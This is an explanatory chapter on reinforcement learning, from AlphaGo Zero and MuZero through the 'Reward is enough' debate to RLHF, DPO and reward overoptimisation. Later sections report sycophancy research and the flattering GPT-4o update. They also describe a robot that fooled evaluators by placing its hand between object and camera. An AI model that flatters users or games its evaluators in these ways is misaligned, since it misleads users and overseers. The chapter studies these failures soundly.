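The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. It began with random play and repeated a cycle of search, self-play and retraining.

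The network takes as input the current and recent arrangements of stones on the board. It outputs a probability p for each possible move, which serves as a policy, and a number v between −1 and 1, which serves as a value function by estimating whether the player to move will win.

**The search.** Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with a *Monte Carlo tree search*. The tree starts at the current position, and its branches are moves. The program descends the tree 1,600 times. At each position on the way down it picks the move with the highest value of

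Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value of the positions that the search has found beyond that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has hardly examined. At the end of each descent the network evaluates one new position, and the program updates the averages along the path.

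Suppose there are two legal moves and c is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.7, 24 visits and an average value of 0.5. Move B has a probability of 0.3, one visit and an average value of 0.3. The formula gives A 0.5 + 0.7 × 5/25 = 0.64 and B 0.3 + 0.3 × 5/2 = 1.05, so the search tries B, even though A has the higher probability and average value. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, and if its average stays at 0.3, the search returns to A after three more visits. Over 1,600 descents, most visits go to moves whose average value stays high as the search explores them further. The share of visits each move receives is the search's own policy, π.

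**Self-play.** The program plays both sides and chooses its moves according to π. It mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the top of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect. Tesauro had predicted that games without dice would need such a source of variety. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program stores every position with its π and z.

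**Retraining.** The network's parameters then change to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c′‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the predicted result differs from the real one. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.3 and the search gave it 0.8, training pushes the 0.3 towards 0.8. The third term, weighted by a small constant c′, penalizes large parameters. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from. After each batch of training, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55%.

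This cycle largely avoids the credit-assignment problem for moves. Plain REINFORCE would make every move in a won game more likely, including the blunders. In AlphaGo Zero, the win or loss trains only the value estimate, while the search provides a separate target for the policy at every position. In effect, the policy is trained by supervised learning to match the stronger play that the network produces when guided by search.

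AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end it won a match against that version 100–0, using one machine with 4 of Google's specialised chips while its opponent used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professional moves more accurately, but the self-taught player beat it within the first day. The self-taught program rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals didn't know. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

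A larger network trained for 40 days, over 29 million games. It then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used nearly the same method but started from human data, and had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The larger network needed look-ahead search to play this well. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, it scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is slightly below the first published AlphaGo.

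### AlphaZero and MuZero

Go suits such a network unusually well, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and don't change when the board is rotated. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues tested whether the method was more general. They removed the tricks that exploited this symmetry and applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They also dropped the 55% test and updated a single network continually.

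| Program and game | Length of training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (larger), Go | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | won 61% of games |

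Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that judged positions using rules people had built and tuned over many years. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. It sometimes gave up pieces for a long-term benefit that older programs didn't count when scoring a position.

The nine hours understate how much experience the system had, because 5,000 of Google's chips were playing games in parallel. An earlier paper on the work, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi. A person who played 20 games of chess a day would need about 6,000 years to play 44 million.

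AlphaZero still used the exact rules whenever it looked ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced these rules with a learned model in a program called MuZero. The network converts recent observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, it produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. It also predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. The search runs entirely on these predictions. Training compares the predictions with what happened, and with the search's choices, over five steps. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, so the model can leave out any detail that doesn't help it predict rewards, values and good moves.

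MuZero used its learned model instead of the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves during the search, and recognise that a game had ended. It still received the legal moves in the real position, and every training game still ran on the real rules. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, it set a new record with a median score of 2,041%, on a scale where a human tester scores 100%, and beat the previous best method on 42 of them. Looking further ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute to a less accurate model. They didn't address games with hidden information, such as poker.

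### What the games supplied

These programs show that reward can produce superhuman skill without human examples, but their developers still gave them a lot of knowledge. They built several things into AlphaGo Zero, including perfect knowledge of the rules, a precise scoring system, a network shaped like the board, and the board's symmetries. They built less into AlphaZero and MuZero, but three conditions stayed the same for all of these programs.

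Games have three advantages for reinforcement learning. The first is a fast simulator, which lets a program play a million games and lose most of them without damaging anything. The second is a set of exact rules, so the experience a computer generates always matches the real game. The third is an unambiguous score, which defines winning the same way in training as in a tournament. Tesauro warned in 1995 that robots and financial trading lack some of these advantages, since a trader may have only a fixed amount of historical data. Formal mathematics has all three, because a computer can check a proof exactly, and DeepMind's AlphaProof later applied AlphaZero's approach there.

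Self-play gives a program an equal opponent at every stage of training, which most tasks don't provide. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the results, as happens with any batch of identical rewards.

The generality was also limited to the training procedure. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that an AlphaZero network trained for chess can't play Go well. To add a fourth game, someone had to supply its rules and train again from the beginning. A general AI would have to move between tasks without that help.

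### The argument of "Reward is enough"

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In *Reward is enough* (2021), he and Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, proposed that the same principle extends to intelligence in general. They hypothesized that every ability we associate with intelligence can be understood as a means of collecting more reward. They also offered a conjecture about how to build an intelligent agent.

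The argument in "Reward is enough" starts from the claim that a rich environment demands many abilities. For example, a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the places if it is to eat through the winter. It may also have to bluff other squirrels that would steal them. The squirrel gets no separate reward for memory or social skill, but it needs both to keep itself fed.

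The next claim is that almost any reward could produce general intelligence. Suppose an agent receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To maximize its reward, it would have to tell pebbles apart and find beaches. It would also benefit from understanding how tides move stones, persuading people to help, and inventing machines to quarry and shape more pebbles. If such a simple reward calls for such varied abilities, designers don't need to find a special reward for intelligence.

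Silver and colleagues hold that the most general and scalable way to maximise reward is to learn by trial and error. An early human might have been born among polar bears or among lions, and no designer could have built in all the knowledge that every such life requires. Recorded data won't cover every need either. Even a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. Silver and colleagues conclude that a powerful reinforcement learning agent, in a rich enough environment, would in practice develop general intelligence. Sutton also favours general learning over built-in knowledge in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" and in the later "Welcome to the Era of Experience", written with Silver.

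"Reward is enough" applies this reasoning even to abilities that seem remote from reward. An agent that understands a shouted warning avoids harm, and a salesperson who chooses words well sells more, so language can increase reward. Imitation can too, since a baby that watches its mother learns faster than one that tries everything alone. On this view, a reward-seeking agent would choose to imitate others, so imitation doesn't need its own training method.

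Silver and colleagues' best existing example is Go. Researchers used to study openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and found it hard to combine the solutions. AlphaZero received a reward only for the final result and learned all these skills together. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

An agent can need an ability and still fail to acquire it. The pebble example describes what the best possible collector would do, but an agent that learns by trial and error also needs a path to that behaviour on which improvements bring more reward along the way. A robot on a beach can earn a steady reward by picking up the pebbles in front of it, whereas founding a company would bring it no pebbles for months. It could easily stay on the beach, like the greedy learner that settles on a mediocre option and never tries the better one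 again. Silver and colleagues address this problem with their conjecture, defining a good agent as one that succeeds in collecting reward, perhaps by means of "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms".

Their hypothesis differs from the older reward hypothesis, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Sutton in 2004. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising some total reward, while "reward is enough" is about the abilities an agent develops as it pursues one such goal. Either could be true without the other. Collecting pebbles might still require intelligence even if some human goals can't be expressed as rewards, and agents might fail to learn much from rewards even if every goal could be expressed that way.

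### Is the claim too vague?

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He objected that "Reward is enough" repeatedly asserts its claim without offering specific evidence. It is easy to tell a story after the fact in which some ability helped an animal get something it wanted. Course slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment, which fits most of its examples.

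Silver and colleagues anticipate part of this complaint. They grant that a designer can produce any behaviour by inventing a reward for it, such as a point for each grammatical sentence. Their much stronger claim is that abilities will arise without rewards of their own, and that many different rewards will lead to similar abilities. Researchers could test this by training agents in one complex world on several unrelated rewards, then measuring whether each agent had learned to remember, plan and communicate. AlphaZero offers small-scale support for the first part of the claim, since it learned openings and endgames from the final result alone.

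The phrase "rich environment" is harder to define. Bacteria live in the same world as squirrels and reproduce very successfully without planning or language. A defender of the claim could reply that a bacterium's environment is different, because Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, and a bacterium's body offers few options. But if an environment counts as rich only when success in it requires intelligence, the claim becomes true by definition. To avoid this, its defenders would have to say in advance which environments and bodies are rich enough.

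Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the explanation altogether, arguing that maximising reward doesn't account for knowledge, language, social intelligence or evolution. He traces the idea to the economists' model of people as calculating maximisers and to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge the link with behaviourism but see an important difference: a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state, such as a memory or a model of the world. MuZero is one such agent. The idea's origins also don't settle whether it is true.

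### Could an agent learn it in practice?

A learner with limited experience may not be able to acquire an ability, even a useful one. Even the version of MuZero that needed less data used 200 million frames for each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A computer can run Atari games much faster than real time, but a robot on a real beach can't speed up the tides, and an agent learning to negotiate has to wait for people to answer.

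Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of *sample efficiency*, meaning that an agent can learn from a practical amount of experience. They accept that the rate of learning depends on the environment and the algorithm, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They respond that a good agent can learn from more than the reward signal. It can learn to predict what it will observe, build a model for planning, and watch other agents. Value estimates also turn a rare reward into frequent feedback, as in temporal-difference learning.

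MuZero's results give this answer some support. With 200 million frames per game, the version that learned a model and reused old experience reached a median of 731% of the human score. Three earlier methods without such a model reached 192% to 431% with the same amount of play. But the answer also narrows the claim. If an agent gets most of its knowledge from predicting observations and watching others, reward is enough as a goal but supplies only a small part of the information. That position is weaker than the title suggests, and many people who doubt the title could accept it.

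### Can one number express every goal?

Some critics object to the form of the reward, a single number at each step. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier.

For example, suppose a delivery robot passes junction A and then junction B, and its owner wants it to turn the same way at both so that pedestrians can predict it. Either direction is fine. A Markov reward assigns one number to each turn at each junction. For always turning left and always turning right to both earn the highest possible total, left and right must tie for the top reward at each junction. But then a robot that turns left at A and right at B earns the same total, so no choice of the four numbers rules out that behavior.

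One way around the problem is to include the robot's previous turn in the description of the situation and reward repeating it. The other is to keep more than one score. For example, the first score could subtract 1 for left at A and for right at B, and the second could subtract 1 for right at A and for left at B. Over one round, both consistent robots get −1 on each score, while each inconsistent robot gets −2 on one of them, so the owner can require at least −1 on both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several scores can pick out any set of acceptable policies, as long as the policies involve no chance.

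In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue against relying on a single number as the reward. A familiar problem with a single number is that enough gains of one kind can offset a harm of another. If a kitchen robot earns 1 for each clean plate and loses 50 for each child it knocks over, 51 clean plates more than offset the penalty for a collision. The owner probably wanted a limit on collisions that no number of clean plates could override. Raising the penalty to a million makes collisions much harder to offset, but the robot may then stay out of the kitchen altogether.

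Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and an aversion to risk. They regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and argue that a solution to the general problem would cover these cases too. That reply is convincing only if a single reward is the general case. The junction example shows that this depends on how much history the agent's description of its situation contains.

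Michael Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), look for the conditions that goals must satisfy for the reward hypothesis to hold. Some condition is necessary. If a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no set of numbers can represent these preferences, because the number for tea would have to be higher than itself. Whether such a preference counts as a goal or a mistake is partly a philosophical question.

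The mathematical results count more against the reward hypothesis than against "Reward is enough", whose argument needs only some simple reward that takes intelligence to maximise. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* leaves open whether reward can induce the right kinds of cognition, as opposed to behaviour. The results still matter to anyone who wants a useful general AI, because an agent that became intelligent by learning to collect pebbles would be of little help to people who couldn't give it their own goals.

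### Evolution's share of the work

"Reward is enough" gives only animals and humans as examples of broad intelligence that developed in a rich environment, and they didn't start from random parameters. According to TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), the paper draws its inspiration from the evolution of natural intelligence. But evolution searches over whole populations and vast stretches of time, and it may supply most of an individual's intelligence before that individual learns anything. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

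The gazelle is Silver and colleagues' own example, and they accept that some knowledge has to be innate. They answer that evolution can also be described as maximising a reward, reproductive success, through mutation and recombination. Evolution might then explain a baby's brain, while learning from an internal reward explains how it develops into an adult's. Engineers could choose other rewards and faster methods. Silver and colleagues also expect learning to matter more, relative to innate knowledge, as environments become richer and lives longer.

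This answer is a better defence of the hypothesis than of the plan for building general AI. If evolution counts as reward maximisation, then natural intelligence suggests that pressure towards one simple measure can produce many abilities. It doesn't follow that a single agent could acquire them by trial and error in a practical amount of time. Pollack and Blair's backgammon player had already shown, on a very small scale, that selection can build skill without reinforcement learning.

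An engineer who wants to use trial and error therefore needs a substitute for what evolution gave the gazelle. AlphaZero didn't need one because chess has exact rules and the program could play 44 million games in only nine hours. Developers of language models use human writing as the substitute, so their systems already have a great deal of knowledge before they receive any reward.

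## Rewards from human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't define it in code, and sometimes can't produce it themselves.

### Teaching a robot to backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its designer would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and the robot might score well on a simple formula without scrambling the egg. The robot can't learn by imitation if its body is so unlike a human's that nobody can demonstrate the movements. A person could score everything the robot does, but an RL agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much to score by hand.

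Christiano and colleagues reduced the amount of human judging needed by training a second neural network, a *reward model*, to predict people's judgements. The agent trained with ordinary RL, using these predictions as its reward. Meanwhile, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model kept training on these choices, so its predictions improved as the agent did. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

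In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours in the background. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and the robot that trained on it flipped less elegantly. The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves, so this result doesn't show how well the robot would have learned from outsiders' judgments.

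Contractors judged most of the more standard tasks after reading a one- or two-sentence description. On eight simulated-robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to matching training on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which needed about 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard learner that trained on the game's score. Random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one.

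When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

### The procedure for language models

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for training language models with human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a base model that predicted internet text, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers.

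The labellers first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them through supervised learning on about 13,000 prompts. This taught it the general form of a helpful reply, so that its later attempts were worth comparing.

Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so it provides much more information than a single choice. Comparing is also easier than scoring. Two people may score the same answer differently even if they agree on how good it is, and Christiano and colleagues had found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

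The third step was to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a copy of the supervised model and replaced its last layer, so that it read a prompt and an answer and output a single number, r. The *Bradley-Terry formula* turns two such numbers into a prediction of which answer a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards predict a 50% chance that the person prefers A. A gap of 1 in A's favour predicts 73%, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings is used in the same way to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

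Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the model predicted 73% for A and the labeller picked A, this quantity is 0.31. If the labeller picked B, it is 1.31, and the parameters change more. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave them unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by setting the average reward of the labellers' own answers to 0.

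In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. No person read these answers during training. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it learned from, so the objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

score = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

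Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training, π₀ the supervised model it started from, and β (beta) the weight of the penalty. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 3, which means the new model is about 20 times as likely to write it as the old one. If β is 0.2, the score is 2.0 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An answer with a reward of 1.7 but a log-ratio of 0.5 would score higher, at 1.6. The average log-ratio over the new model's answers is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, so engineers call this term the KL penalty.

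### What InstructGPT achieved

Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the rate of invented facts was 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the training data.

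The comparison with GPT-3 shows how much of a large model's ability can go unused when it is trained only to predict text. It doesn't show that the small model had more knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered scores on several standard language tests, though mixing some pretraining into the RLHF stage reversed most of the drop.

Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. The preferences therefore carried over well to new labellers, but the test was narrow because these were similar people from the same hiring agencies.

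### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result: under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times the answer's log-ratio, plus an amount that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so this extra amount cancels, and the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the reward model. Suppose β is 0.2, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of 2 and the rejected one −3. The implied gap is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which corresponds to a 73% predicted chance of the preferred answer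 being chosen. Training raises that figure by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO works from stored comparisons, like supervised learning, and the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. Strictly speaking, it isn't reinforcement learning, although it is designed to reach the same optimum. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat RLHF with PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

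### When the learned reward keeps rising and quality falls

A reward model only approximates people's judgements, so training a policy against it favours answers that it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every version of a model would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models against the smaller ones, in most runs without a KL penalty.

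The learned reward kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

R = d (a − b ln d)

where R is the gain in true quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain is 1 at d = 1 and peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It drops to 0.98 at d = 5 and reaches zero at about 7.4, where all the training has left the model no better than it was at the start.

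Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall in quality. If the learned reward were true quality plus some noise, picking the highest-scoring answers would partly mean picking those with errors in their favor, so quality would rise more slowly than the reward. But Gao and colleagues prove that, with well-behaved noise, quality would still rise. A decline means that some features that accompany quality in ordinary answers no longer do so in extreme ones. Length is a likely example, since a fuller answer is often better until the model starts padding.

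Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline or made it milder, while fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave a reward model barely better than chance. In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve quality for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO-type methods and found that correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

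The number of human comparisons sets a limit of its own. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, in a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller holds the gain back. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, the formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. It implies steeply diminishing returns. Leaving constants aside, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 11%. The analysis assumes that someone chose the answer pairs in advance, however. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the improved model's answers, as Christiano and colleagues did.

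### When people reward flattery

More data can't correct an error that the raters share. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

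Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause of sycophancy in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

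Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a small bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the model. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 62% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the endorsement earns about 0.5 more reward. With a KL weight of 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12, which raises the rate from 20% to 75%. If the starting model had endorsed the belief only once in 1,000 answers, the rate would rise to just over 1%, so the bias has much less effect on a model that already gives the right answer reliably.

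Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user stated a false belief. On roughly 30 to 40% of them, the reward models scored agreeing with the user higher on average than correcting the user. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that endorse a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would bring the rate back to 20%. But applying the penalty requires a program that reliably detects endorsement, and a model could learn in training to exploit that program's mistakes too.

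Newer evidence weakens the claim that people prefer agreeable answers simply because they like being agreed with. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is often correct, and they took this into account when grading answers in three collections of human comparisons. For each collection, they subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

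When users made false claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Flattery therefore seems to depend heavily on who rates the answers and what developers ask them to judge. This is encouraging, because developers control both. But according to Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis, even a modest preference for agreeing with false beliefs is enough to cause problems.

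OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

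Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. User approval was part of both the reward and the test, which made the test poor at revealing that approval was the wrong target. Users may not notice the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

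### Does human judgement set a ceiling?

These failures lead to a more general objection, that a reward based on human judgement can't teach a distinction people can't make. If raters can't tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one, they will choose each about half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives both about the same reward, so training doesn't favour the correct one. If the wrong proof reads better, training will favour it. This matters for general AI because a system well above human level would presumably produce a lot of work that raters couldn't assess.

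OpenAI accepted an early form of this objection in 2017, when it wrote that its method was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". One of its robots was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the object.

Human feedback limits a model to what people can recognise as good, which can be far above what they can do themselves. If a hundred people each answered a set of questions, a model that always gave the answer people liked best would outperform nearly all of them. Evaluators helped train the robot to do a backflip without having to control it themselves, and some agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on human feedback played Atari games at a superhuman level. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier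 to collect than expert demonstrations, which is part of the reason developers moved beyond imitation.

Pooling judgements raises the limit further. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of 25 raters is right about 98% of the time. Pooling doesn't cancel errors that raters share, such as a taste for flattery. How much easier it is to judge something than to produce it also depends on the task. Anyone can judge a backflip in two seconds, but finding the flaw in the design of a medical trial may take as much expertise as designing one.

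A second way to raise the limit is to help the rater. OpenAI fixed the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. For a long written answer, another AI model can list possible errors, check quotations against their sources or run the code. The rater then answers several narrow questions, such as whether a quotation matches, instead of one hard question about the whole answer. Sharma and colleagues take their findings as a reason to move beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings". But a rater who can't check a model's criticism has to trust the model.

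A third approach, called *AI feedback*, replaces most of the raters with a language model that applies a standard written by people. Rafailov and colleagues describe early work in which a model produced comparisons about harmlessness and people contributed only a written *rubric*, or list of criteria. A rubric for medical advice might give one point for naming the symptoms that need emergency care and one for asking about other medicines, and subtract two for a wrong dose. A specialist can write the rubric once and a model can apply it to millions of answers, so the reward can reflect better judgement than an ordinary rater has. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or from models, which need not inherit the raters' biases.

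But a rubric can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to mislead an AI judge, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had a model turn them into grading criteria. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and compared it with versions trained with rubrics that downplayed them. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose values they expected to cause it. Values picked at random shifted the results in both directions. Even so, a criterion that sounds kind can reward the flattery that developers hoped to avoid by replacing human raters.

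All three approaches let a reward reflect more than an average rater's unaided opinion, but none of them helps when nobody can say what a good result looks like, even with assistance.

### How developers combine feedback in 2026

Developers now seldom rely on one source of reward. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces how the standard training method changed. InstructGPT's three stages (training on examples, training a reward model, and RL) remained the norm through 2023. In 2024 developers added more stages, including RL on answers that a program can check, and in 2025 DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale RL central. In 2026 many developers train separate specialist models for different subjects, then train a single model to learn from all of them.

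Human preferences are still used in these training recipes, though often indirectly. In a typical modern pipeline, the model writes new answers over many rounds, and a reward model or an AI judge scores them. Lambert reports that training now relies heavily on AI graders wherever a program can't check the answer.

Developers who use several rewards have to decide how much each one should count. OpenAI said in 2025 that its rewards covered whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The simplest way to combine such scores is a weighted sum, but a poor choice of weights can let style outweigh correctness. Suppose correctness counts for 0.2 and a preference score between 0 and 1 counts for 0.8. A wrong answer with a preference score of 0.9 gets 0.72, while a correct one with a preference score of 0.4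 gets 0.52.

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ranking instead of adding. It ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and uses a learned preference score only to order the answers within each group. In the paper's example with six answers, a wrong answer has the highest preference score. Ranking by preference alone would give that answer the largest possible advantage, +2, but under G3PO its advantage is −0.4, so it becomes less likely.

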